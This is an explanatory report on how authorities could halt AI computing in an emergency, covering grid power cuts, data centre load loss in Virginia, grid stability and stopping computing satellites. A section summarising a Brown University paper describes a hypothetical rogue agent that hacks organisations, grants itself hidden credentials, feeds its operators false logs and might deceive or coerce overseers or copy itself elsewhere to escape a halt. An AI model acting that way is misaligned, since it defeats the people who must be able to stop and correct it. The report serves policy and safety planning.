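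Private contracts can also let a utility reduce a data centre's electricity. OpenAI plans a campus in Effingham County, Georgia, that will eventually need about 3,200 megawatts. Georgia Power may reduce the supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high, according to the Czech news report *OpenAI hledá využití pro kontroverzní datacentra, chce z nich dělat ochránce domácností* from SMARTmania. The state's regulator approved the 25-year contract in August 2026. Even at the maximum reduction, the campus would still get 2,200 megawatts from the grid, enough for more than 1.5 million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each.

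During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators and leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). This is a sensible way for a grid operator to save electricity, but it would be the wrong result in an AI emergency because the computers would keep running.

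Automatic load shedding is the oldest and fastest method. When demand exceeds supply, the generators on a grid slow down together and the frequency of the current falls. At preset frequencies, relays in local substations disconnect groups of customers without an external command. In Great Britain, the normal frequency is 50 hertz and the first stage of disconnection begins at 48.8 hertz. On 9 August 2019, after several generators failed within moments of each other, this stage disconnected about 1.1 million customers.

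Local relays can cut power when the grid's frequency falls, without receiving a message. A kill switch that worked the same way would not detect a dangerous AI system, because such a system does not change the frequency. Operators could in theory lower the frequency on purpose, but that would cut off homes and businesses, while most data centres would switch to their batteries and generators.

Some of these policies may also make a later halt harder. Operators who expect interruptions have a reason to buy generators, and Ireland expects new data centres to provide generation or storage that matches their demand. In Britain, gas networks received 113 enquiries from data centre developers in 2024 and 2025, about three-quarters of them in 2025, according to Data Centre Review. If developers install gas generation, authorities would need to control either the generators or their gas supply, as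 well as the electricity line.

### Brown University's study of a power shutdown

In an October 2026 white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues ask whether US authorities could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough.

They place the power cut at the top of a six-rung ladder, as the least precise and most costly response:

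| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely |
| 2 | Disconnect from the network voluntarily, revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system holds credentials nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
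| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network companies and data centre operators | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

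The case for the sixth rung depends on a mid-level emergency, in which a moderately dangerous system is running on known hardware and nobody can shut down the software. Colgan and colleagues expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if the threat were to civilisation.

Their scenario begins with a mid-sized firm that licenses an advanced model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs it as an agent on rented equipment in a shared data centre. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than defenders can respond. It also gives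 the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

This is a plausible case for a power cut, because the location is known and the gentler measures have failed for ordinary reasons. But in a shared building, it could also shut down other companies' servers, unless someone can cut power to only the racks that the firm rents.

The lower rungs might fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, the AI system has compromised the monitoring, or people cannot agree quickly that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could cause these failures by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge. The failures would then share a cause and could all happen at once.

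The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, backup power on the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The main obstacle is legal, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). Electricity rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order the disconnection, but the system might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

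The best-known federal emergency power over electricity seems unsuited to cutting off a data centre. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary compel generation or grid connections in an emergency, which the department's regulations define as an unexpected shortage of electricity. In a case about keeping a Michigan coal plant open, a federal appeals court held that this is a narrow power of last resort, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026). A data centre with plenty of electricity and a dangerous AI system hardly fits the definition of an emergency. This is an inference from the statute and the ruling, which did not concern AI.

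Colgan and colleagues' conclusion applies to shutdowns the government has to compel. A data centre operator who agrees there is an emergency can open the breakers without waiting for a court. If the operator refuses, Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route and the grid a weak fallback. The engineering supports this view, because even an instant, lawful order to the utility would leave the backup supply on. To cut that supply too, an order would have to bind whoever controls the batteries and generators.

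The paper finds the same gap in current policy proposals, which concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and give too little detail on how to carry out the decision. It also acknowledges that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

### Energy as a lever before an emergency

Control over electricity may be more useful before an emergency than during one. A company can copy a model in minutes, but a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, transformers, cooling, permits and often years of planning with a utility. Each of these gives authorities a chance to ask what the site is for and how it would shut down.

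Some electricity users already have to report what they use power for or how much they use. Hydro-Québec, the province's electricity company, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency miners, and a customer who hides mining behind another stated use can face different charges later. The European Union requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use each year. A connection agreement could require a data centre to have breakers that cut off the servers from every power source, and to prove in a yearly test that they work. An AI safety regulator could judge whether an AI model was dangerous, and the utility could rely on the regulator's certificate instead of making that judgement itself.

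A large data centre that generates its own power can still be detected. The Atlantic's *Inside the Dirty, Dystopian World of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that imagery revealed up to 35 gas turbines at Colossus. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that off-grid projects rely on many of the same scarce components as grid-connected ones. RAND was studying shortages, but the small number of suppliers could also help authorities learn who is building a large power plant.

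Colossus also shows that permits are a slow way to control a data centre's electricity supply. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing over at least 35 turbines that it says the company installed and ran without the required permits. The company argued that the turbines were mobile sources of pollution and needed none. A federal judge rejected that argument in November 2026 and let the case continue, according to *Суд разрешил продолжить иск против xAI из-за 35 газовых турбин дата-центра Colossus* (2026), a Russian news report. She has not ruled on whether the company broke the law. If the allegation is correct, the company was generating power without the required permits before the dispute reached court.

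In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, but expect chips to be the more reliable target. Chips are closer to the activity governments want to control, and few companies can make them. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and distributed training allows several smaller sites to work as one. But their argument concerns governments that might cheat on a treaty, and a commercial campus with a utility contract is much easier to find than a secret one.

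Small sites are a problem even within one country. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that might contribute to a large training run. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, such a site would draw about 7 megawatts, less than a tenth of the threshold in the Texas law. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could keep a dangerous system going are therefore smaller and more numerous than the ones that could have created it. A single server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts, which would not stand out on an office building's electricity bill.

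## What a sudden halt does to the power system

When a data centre stops drawing electricity, the power stations that supplied it keep generating until something reduces their output. A large grid can absorb the loss of one site, but a halt order that stopped dozens of sites at once could disturb the supply several states away. On a smaller grid, it might cause a blackout.

### Why generation has to match demand

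Power lines store almost no energy, so generators have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. In most power stations, steam, gas or water pushes a turbine while the electrical load resists its motion. These stations' generators turn in step across the whole grid, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. If a large load disappears, the steam, gas or water still pushes as hard as before but the turbines meet less resistance, so they all speed up.

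A sudden halt also raises voltage. Voltage drops as current flows through lines and transformers, and operators compensate with equipment such as capacitor banks, which raise the voltage near large users. When the load vanishes, the drop shrinks but the capacitors stay connected. The rise in voltage is greatest near the sites that stopped, whereas the change in frequency spreads across the whole grid.

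The frequency starts to rise at a rate of

ΔP·f₀ / (2·H·S)

hertz per second. ΔP is the surplus, meaning the power that generators produce beyond what customers now use. The normal frequency is f₀, and S is the combined rating of the generators that turn in step. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply that rated output, so those parts store H·S in total. The 2 is there because the energy of a spinning object grows with the square of its speed, so making it turn 1% faster takes about 2% more energy.

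The table applies the formula to a sudden loss of 3.8 gigawatts on two illustrative grids. The larger is similar in size to the Eastern Interconnection, which serves most of eastern North America, and the smaller to Great Britain's grid.

| | Large grid | Small grid |
|---|---|---|
| Combined rating of generators (S) | 500 GW | 30 GW |
| Normal frequency (f₀) | 60 Hz | 50 Hz |
| Inertia constant (H) | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
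| Initial rise in frequency | 0.06 Hz per second | 0.8 Hz per second |
| Time to rise by half a hertz if nothing responded | 9 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

European rules require generators to stay connected up to at least 51.5 hertz. Above that, some may disconnect to avoid damage, and if too many disconnect at once, the surplus turns into a shortage. The small grid would reach that frequency in about two seconds if no generator reduced its output. Wind and solar farms usually add no inertia because they connect through electronics. If they supplied half the small grid's power, S would be 15 gigawatts and the frequency would rise twice as fast.

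Spreading the same reduction over 10 minutes would cut demand by about 380 megawatts a minute. After the first second, the surplus would be 6 megawatts instead of 3,800. Generators on the small grid would have to lower their combined output by 1.3% a minute, which gas and hydroelectric plants can generally manage. But the average server would run for five more minutes, which may be long enough for a capable system to copy itself elsewhere.

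A halt at one site needs no such ramp. Losing 100 megawatts of demand would raise the small grid's frequency by only 0.02 hertz per second. Operators in continental Europe hold reserves against a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts of generation or demand, so problems begin with halts of several gigawatts.

Ending AI jobs in software can also cause a sudden loss of load, even if nobody opens a breaker, because AI chips draw much less power when they have no work. If servers that draw 3.8 gigawatts at full demand fell to an illustrative 30% of that, the grid would lose about 2.7 gigawatts of load within seconds.

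### The Virginia event of July 2024

Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world, and many of them disconnected from the grid at once on three occasions between July 2024 and July 2026. These unplanned events tested how a large grid copes with a sudden loss of computing load.

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230,000-volt line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main grids, reconstructs what followed in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Protective equipment disconnected the line in 42 milliseconds, then reconnected it several times in case the fault had gone. The fault remained, so each attempt caused another dip in voltage. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted no more than 66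 milliseconds, but the local voltage fell to between 25 and 40% of normal.

Data centres can cover one voltage dip with their batteries and return to the grid moments later. Many of these sites also had a control that counted dips. Typically, three within a minute would switch a site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres, and the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it.

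Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks. NERC judged that neither rise had threatened reliability, but warned that larger losses of load could.

### The Virginia event of July 2026

About 1,500 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid again on 17 February 2025, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. A much larger loss came at 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, when protective equipment shut down another 230,000-volt line after a mechanical failure. One group of data centres disconnected in response to the fault, which raised the voltage and caused a second group to disconnect.

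Published figures for the size of the loss differ because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Just over 3,000 MW | The fall in demand that early reports gave |
| 2,970 MW | The first wave |
| 1,099 MW | The second wave |
| 3,779 MW | The fall in PJM's total demand, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW |
| Nearly 3,900 MW | PJM's description in November 2026 |

On the day of the event, McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reported a loss of more than 3 gigawatts, or about 3% of demand, which is close to the size of the first wave alone. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, later told PJM's operating committee that about 3.8 gigawatts had moved to backup power, probably because of how the sites respond to voltage dips. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, was still using the lower figure in August,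 after Wharton's report.

The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, about 290 more than the fall in total demand. Some of the first sites may have returned to the grid before the last ones left, or demand elsewhere may have risen, as it usually does on a summer morning. The best single figure is about 3.8 gigawatts, and the difference between that and the early reports need not be due to another kind of customer.

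PJM lowered the output of its generators and used other equipment to bring the voltage down. The imbalance was back within its permitted limit in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30. Bob Marshall, whose company Ting Labs runs a network of home sensors, told McLaughlin that the grid took about 10 minutes to stabilise fully. His sensors detected disturbances as far away as Chicago, and customers in northern Virginia reported flickering lights and noises from their refrigerators.

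The best available estimate of the peak frequency is almost 60.1 hertz. *Three Points on One Interconnection*, by the hobbyist blogger kilovar1959, includes a trace from a consultant's home monitor that shows this peak. The evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the 2024 event, when a loss less than half as large raised the frequency about half as much.

Dominion Energy, the local utility, denied disconnecting anyone. A spokesperson said the sites' own controls had moved them to backup power "for a very short period of time" (theenergynewsbeat, *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*). So the grid lost the load while most of the computing could continue. An official watching only the demand figures might have concluded that 3.8 gigawatts of computing had stopped.

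A halt at some sites could cause a second wave by pushing their neighbours onto backup power. In July 2026, the second wave was 37% as large as the first. If a 3-gigawatt halt had the same effect, the grid would lose more than 4 gigawatts of demand, and the neighbouring sites would still be computing. This is an inference from one event, and the result would depend on the local voltage and each site's control settings.

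### Rules to keep data centres connected

Grid operators want data centres to have better ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. In both July events, the faults were routine and the protective equipment cleared them correctly. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were disconnecting too early. Wind and solar farms once caused a similar problem, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

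In September 2026, PJM (2026) proposed that large computing sites be required to stay connected through faults that protective equipment clears normally. On 16 November, it filed a detailed version with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity in the United States. According to PJM (2026), the November version covers data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 50 megawatts or more and sets voltage and frequency requirements. The rules would take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to show that they comply before connecting, while existing ones would have a year.

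PJM claims the July event would have been milder if data centres had followed these rules. This seems right, since the line fault was brief and the second wave happened only because the first had raised the voltage.

Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC also submitted a proposal to FERC in November. NERC's standards would apply well beyond PJM's territory. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that FERC ordered NERC in July to file mandatory standards for computing loads by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC must also propose criteria for registering the companies behind these loads, which would make those companies directly accountable for compliance. Wharton said in August that NERC's first phase would not set minimum ride-through requirements,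 and that PJM expected those to follow in 2027. PJM's proposal would therefore introduce ride-through rules sooner, but only in its own region.

The load that a halt could remove is growing. PJM already serves around 10 gigawatts of large computing load, and more than a third of that amount dropped off the grid in the July event. PJM forecasts up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030. If the same share of the resulting 40 gigawatts dropped off at once, the grid would lose about 15 gigawatts of load, enough to make the frequency of the illustrative large grid rise at 0.23 hertz per second. A halt order could affect sites across 13 states at once, which a single line fault is unlikely to do.

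### The conflict with a kill switch

The proposed ride-through rules would keep data centres connected during grid faults, while a kill switch has to disconnect them quickly. Equipment can meet both requirements if it can distinguish a fault from a halt order. The rules would exclude a simple design in which any loss of grid voltage stops the servers. That design would have halted much of northern Virginia's computing one Wednesday morning because of a single broken line.

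Limits on how fast demand may change would conflict more directly with a halt. FERC told PJM in June 2026 that it was concerned about the lack of such limits, and PJM says it will develop them next. A limit might apply even when a site cuts its demand on purpose. The rules could exempt halt orders at individual sites, since the grid can tolerate losing any one of them, but require coordination when an order covers several gigawatts.

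Coordination would require a list of the sites and their demand. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* describes a registry PJM proposed for this kind of information, covering every site in its territory that draws at least 50 megawatts. PJM also told Reuters that it has no authority to curtail individual sites and would depend on utilities and state governments. Whoever issued a halt order would therefore have to warn PJM so it could lower generation, and separately contact those able to stop the sites.

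PJM already has a procedure for moving large users off the grid in a planned way. During a heatwave on 2 July 2026, it warned them that it might tell them to be ready to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes, according to ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in part of the region. PJM did not use the procedure during that heatwave. The grid can easily handle the switch with 15 minutes' notice, but that would be far too long to wait in many AI emergencies.

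A better approach would be to stop the computing at once and let the electrical load fall slowly. There are at least three ways to do this, and nobody appears to have built any of them into a kill switch:

- **Load banks.** These are large resistors that turn electricity into heat. Data centres already use them to test generators. A site could transfer its demand to load banks as its servers stopped, then switch them off in steps. They would need to be as large as the load they replaced, and would need their own cooling.
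- **Power smoothing in the servers.** Nvidia's GB300 systems, announced in 2025, can keep drawing power after a workload ends and reduce it gradually. This needs no new equipment at the site. But the chips have to stay switched on, and the authorities would have to trust that they had stopped doing useful work.
- **Batteries on the grid.** A large battery can start charging in a fraction of a second and absorb the surplus. If generators took 10 minutes to reduce their output by 3.8 gigawatts, the batteries would have to absorb about 320 megawatt-hours. They would need a combined power of 3.8 gigawatts and enough room to charge. California and Texas each have more than 10 gigawatts of grid batteries, although many would be full or busy at any given moment.

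Batteries look like the best option because they allow the servers to lose power immediately and are outside the data centre, where a compromised AI system is less likely to control them. Where there are too few batteries, staff could halt the most dangerous sites first and disconnect the others from outside networks until they can be halted too. Disconnecting those sites might still reduce power demand suddenly, since servers that depend on outside data or customers' requests would soon have nothing to process.

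### Reducing output at the power stations

Most generators respond to a surplus without receiving a message. A governor measures the turbine's speed and partly closes the fuel, steam or water valve when the turbine speeds up. A common setting, called 5% droop, would take a generator from full output to none if the frequency rose by 5%. At 60.1 hertz, a 500-megawatt generator with that setting would reduce its output by about 17 megawatts, leaving aside the small deviations that governors are set to ignore. A plant already at its minimum stable output cannot reduce it further without shutting down.

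Governors stop the frequency from rising further but do not bring it back to normal. The grid operator's control system does that by sending new output targets to selected plants every few seconds. If the operator received a halt signal with the size and location of the load about to disconnect, plants could begin to reduce output before the frequency rose.

Even this could be too slow for the small grid. The operator could instead trip several generators at the moment the data centres stopped, using links like those utilities use for direct transfer trip. Tripping four 900-megawatt units would remove 3.6 of the 3.8 gigawatts of surplus, and the frequency would rise by less than 0.05 hertz per second.

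It would be a mistake to trip those generators as soon as someone issued the halt order. If the data centres failed to obey and kept drawing power, the grid would be short of 3.6 gigawatts. The frequency would fall by about 0.8 hertz per second, and Great Britain's grid would start disconnecting customers automatically within two seconds if nothing else responded. The generators should therefore trip only after meters at each site's grid connection show that the load has gone. The meters would show the same thing if a site had only moved to backup power. Tripping the generators would still be right for the grid in that case, but a separate check inside the building would have to confirm that the servers had stopped.

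Gas and hydroelectric units are the best candidates for a sudden shutdown because they can restart fairly quickly. A nuclear reactor is a poor candidate because it still needs cooling after it shuts down and may take a day or more to restart.

### A power plant that serves one data centre

A plant that supplies only one data centre has no other customers to take its surplus. If a 100-megawatt plant with an inertia constant of 4 seconds lost its whole load, its frequency would rise by 60/(2×4), or 7.5 hertz per second. Turbines are commonly set to trip at about 10% above normal speed, and the plant's turbine would reach that speed in 0.8 seconds unless its governor acted first.

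Manufacturers design turbines to handle a sudden loss of load, because a broken cable could cause one at any time. The governor cuts most of the fuel supply in a fraction of a second, and the turbine either settles at its normal speed with almost no load or shuts down automatically. A halt signal can make the stop gentler by closing the fuel valve just as the breakers to the servers open, so the turbine doesn't speed up much.

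Such a site is the easiest place to build a bidirectional halt, because one company may own both ends, a short private cable can carry the signal, and a mistaken trip affects nobody else's electricity. The cooling still has to run until the servers are off. A large gas turbine may not run steadily at the low output the pumps and fans need, so the cooling system should have its own batteries or a small generator not connected to the servers.

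If the plant is also connected to the public grid, its surplus power will flow there. The grid may be able to take it, but the connection agreement may not allow it. Protective equipment would then open the line and leave the turbine with no load. If instead the plant trips and the data centre keeps running, 100 megawatts of demand moves to the grid without warning.

FERC has already recognised sites where the customer's load stops when the on-site generator stops. In a June 2026 order about PJM, it exempted certain combined heat and power plants from a 50-megawatt threshold in the rules on on-site generation. The plants must show that "when their generating facility trips offline, the load follows" (order quoted in National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026). An example is a factory that cannot operate without the plant's steam. A data centre with a reliable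 halt link would behave similarly. However, the exemption does not cover an ordinary gas plant that supplies only electricity, and FERC was concerned with demand on the grid rather than AI safety.

### Bringing the load back

A sudden return of load has the opposite effect to a sudden loss and can be worse. If 3.8 gigawatts came back at once, the small grid's frequency would fall by 0.8 hertz per second, towards the level where relays disconnect homes and businesses. The returning sites might also need more power than before the halt, because their batteries would be recharging and their chillers catching up.

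The 2024 event showed that sites reconnect in different ways. With an ordinary battery system, the load returns automatically soon after the voltage recovers. Sites that use a heavy flywheel to keep a generator turning until a diesel engine takes over usually have to be reconnected by hand, as do sites that count voltage dips. NERC found no serious problems when the load came back that day, but it advised grid operators to agree with large users on how fast they may reconnect. It considers these rates as important as the rates at which generators change their output.

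The signed release that lets a site restart after a halt could include a start time and a maximum rate at which its power demand may rise. At 380 megawatts a minute, 3.8 gigawatts of demand would take 10 minutes to return, but a slower restart would be sensible because restarts are seldom urgent. Restarting one site at a time would also let the authorities check that the dangerous system had not started running again.

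### Restarting a grid that has gone dark

If a halt blacked out a region, or if authorities had deliberately cut its power, the grid would need a black start, which means restarting without power from outside. Most power stations cannot start alone because they need electricity for pumps, fans and controls. The few that can are typically hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. Each of these sends power along a line to another station, which starts in turn, and operators reconnect customers in small blocks to keep the generators steady. They then join these islands of supply into one grid.

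Large data centres should come late in this process. In an island with only 1 gigawatt of generators, an inertia constant of 4 seconds and a frequency of 50 hertz, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre in one step would make the frequency fall at about 0.6 hertz per second. Connecting a 10-megawatt block would have a tenth of that effect.

Spain and Portugal had to restart in this way after they lost power at 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025. Investigators convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, described a cascade in which high voltage tripped generators and losing them raised the voltage further. Data centres did not cause the blackout, but a sudden halt of data centres also raises voltage, as the Virginia events of July 2024 and July 2026 showed. Halting the same number of servers would therefore be more dangerous on a grid where the voltage was already high.

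Operators restarted the Iberian grid using hydroelectric and other plants that could start without power from the grid, and electricity from France and Morocco. Portugal restored its transmission grid shortly after midnight, and Spain did so by about four in the morning. Recovery from a wider shutdown would take longer if neighbouring countries had also lost power, since they could not supply any.

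Mobile phone networks failed across much of both countries as backup batteries ran out. Grid control does not normally depend on public networks. European rules require grid operators and the plants that help with a restart to have voice links with at least 24 hours of backup power. A restart that took several days could outlast that backup.

### When each side needs the other

A halt across several layers could shut down computers that the grid needs to recover from a failure. Suppose a utility has moved its forecasting, staff scheduling and maintenance records to a commercial data centre. If a halt order shuts down that data centre and the grid then fails, engineers trying to restore power will need computers that cannot run until the power is back.

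Chip licences could create the same deadlock, because every chip in Petrie's design needs a new licence after a power cut. If the utility ran its control software on such chips, they would need a network connection to the licensing authority, and the network might not work until the utility restored power to it.

Containing an AI system makes it harder to restore the grid. If the authorities disabled the networks before restoring power, as Gruetzemacher suggests, crews would still have to communicate with distant power stations and substations. They would need links that keep working when everything else is off, on equipment that carries no other traffic.

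The practical solution is to exempt the computers and communications needed for grid recovery from the halt. They should run on ordinary processors that need no licence, at sites with their own power, and staff should practise restarting the grid without any commercial data centre. An AI system might try to escape the halt by running on the exempt systems, so they should be few and too small to run a large model.

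## Stopping computers in orbit

A satellite that runs AI models makes its own electricity from sunlight, so no utility can cut its power. Its operator can order it to switch off the processors, but this works only if the order arrives and the satellite still responds to commands.

### What is in orbit and what is planned

The computing satellites now in orbit are small. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of the cost and engineering of orbital computing, describes a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip, which the start-up Starcloud launched in 2025, and a group of 12 Chinese satellites that has run an Alibaba language model. China launched another, Supercomputing-1, in September 2026, and Google launched a test satellite in October with four AI chips and 1,000 watts of solar power, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s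 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. One eight-chip server on the ground draws about ten times as much power as Google's satellite has.

SpaceX has a much larger plan called Starmind, a network of up to a million computing satellites that would connect to the ground through Starlink, the company's satellite internet service. Tom's Hardware reports that the first satellite design has 120 kilowatts for computing. That would power about 85 AI chips at 1.4 kilowatts each.

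On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, conditionally authorised Starmind. The order, DA 26-1273, sets four deadlines, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). The table's last column assumes that every satellite has 120 kilowatts for computing.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Power for computing |
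|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 0.12 MW |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW |

SpaceX would lose the authorisation if it missed the deadlines. If it met the second deadline, Starmind would use more power than all the large computing sites that the grid operator PJM serves today.

The FCC has accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding space debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres. To go higher, the company must apply again with a final plan. It also asked to move old satellites from the higher orbits into disposal orbits instead of letting them burn up in the atmosphere. The FCC refused for lack of data, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. In a letter to the FCC in May, SpaceX (2026) listed room for at most 199,880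 satellites below 600 kilometres, which is enough to meet the 2035 deadline but not the 2038 one.

New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes approval conditions about orbits, backup radio frequencies, debris and deadlines, but none about stopping the computing.

Whether Starmind ever matters depends mainly on the cost of launches. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of orbital computing would cost $48.2 billion over five years if launches cost $250 a kilogram, and $35 billion at $100 a kilogram. A data centre on the ground with a grid connection would cost $37.6 billion. Launches cost about $1,500 a kilogram when the study appeared in May 2026. To reach $100, SpaceX would have to fly both stages of its new rocket, Starship, about ten times each.

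Even at $100, the advantage is small, and it could disappear if the radiators that cool the chips were no better than those on the International Space Station, which could add $3.5 billion. Nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit, and Forethought's figures assume a satellite network loses 38% of its computing capacity over five years. SpaceX has warned its investors that orbital computing is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026). Amazon, a competitor, called SpaceX's plan a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*.

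Forethought concludes that orbit probably won't hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but could take much or even most new capacity during the 2030s. This assumes that AI does not transform the economy first. In Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts of computing in 2031, while in its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030.

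The links between satellites carry too little data to train the largest models, so Forethought expects the satellites to run models that are already trained, at least early on. Shutting down computers in orbit would therefore usually stop copies of a model that also exists on the ground.

### Where a satellite's power goes

A Starmind satellite's solar array would generate up to 250 kilowatts, New Atlas reports. Satellites usually send solar power through a control unit, which also charges a battery, and then divide it between two branches. One branch supplies the payload, the equipment that does the satellite's job, which in this case is the AI processors. The other supplies the platform: the flight computer, thrusters, heaters, and radio and laser equipment.

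A switch on the payload's branch of the power circuit disconnects the payload from both the battery and the solar array, while the platform keeps its power. It does the same job as a breaker between the batteries and the servers in a data centre.

Darkness would not stop the computers. Some of the planned orbits follow the line between day and night, where sunlight is almost continuous. Others are tilted 30 degrees to the equator. A satellite in one of these orbits at an altitude of 560 kilometres spends up to about 35 minutes of each 96-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow, and a 70-kilowatt-hour battery would run a 120-kilowatt payload for that long.

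### Ways to stop the computing

The results in the table are inferred from how satellites ordinarily work.

| Stop | Effect on the computing | Effect on collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new work at ground stations | Work already aboard continues | None |
| Switch off the payload | Stops at once | None |
| Cut the laser links | Continues, mostly isolated | Continues for a while with outdated information |
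| Turn the solar panels away from the sun | Stops when the battery runs low | Continues only if the platform still has power |
| Enter safe mode | Usually stops | May stop until the operator intervenes |
| Deorbit | May continue for months | Continues while the fuel and controls last |

Refusing work at the ground stations is easy to undo and does not endanger any satellite. It would stop a service that only answers customers' requests, but not an agent that had already started a long task or could get more work from a neighbouring satellite by laser.

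Cutting the laser links would isolate the program more thoroughly, but it would also block the commands that Starmind would normally receive by laser. The satellite would stop receiving updates about objects in its path and stop reporting its position to others. SpaceX's satellites estimate their own positions and can manoeuvre without waiting for a person, so they would still have some ability to avoid collisions at first, but the predictions they rely on would become less accurate over time.

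An operator could in principle stop the computers by turning the satellite's solar panels away from the sun. SpaceX told the FCC in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that it was studying this manoeuvre as a way to make satellites look less bright from the ground. It is hard to control as a halt because power falls with the cosine of the angle. A 250-kilowatt array turned 85 degrees from the sun still produces about 22 kilowatts. If the platform needed 5 kilowatts, the rest could run about 12 chips. At 89 degrees the array would produce just over 4 kilowatts, and the platform would slowly drain its battery. Many satellites automatically switch off their payload when power runs short, which would stop the chips, but the operator could use that same switch directly without turning the panels.

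Safe mode is a satellite's standard response to a serious fault. The flight computer turns off all non-essential systems, points the solar panels at the sun and waits for instructions. This normally shuts down the payload, but it often suspends manoeuvres as well. Suspending manoeuvres may be acceptable for a day on a single satellite, but it makes safe mode a poor way to stop 100,000 satellites at once.

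Judging by figures in SpaceX's letter, deorbiting a satellite from Starmind's lower orbits takes about three months. Its payload could keep computing for most of the descent unless someone switched it off. At the end of a satellite's life, SpaceX plans to remove stored energy from sources such as its fuel tanks and batteries, which would make a halt permanent but would not speed it up.

### Why the satellite has to stay under control

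Unlike a data centre without power, a dead satellite keeps moving, at about 7.6 kilometres a second, and can't avoid collisions. SpaceX reports that its satellites made an average of about 40 manoeuvres each in 2025. At that rate, 100,000 satellites would make about 11,000 a day. Most manoeuvres avoid a very small risk, so a day without them might pass without an accident.

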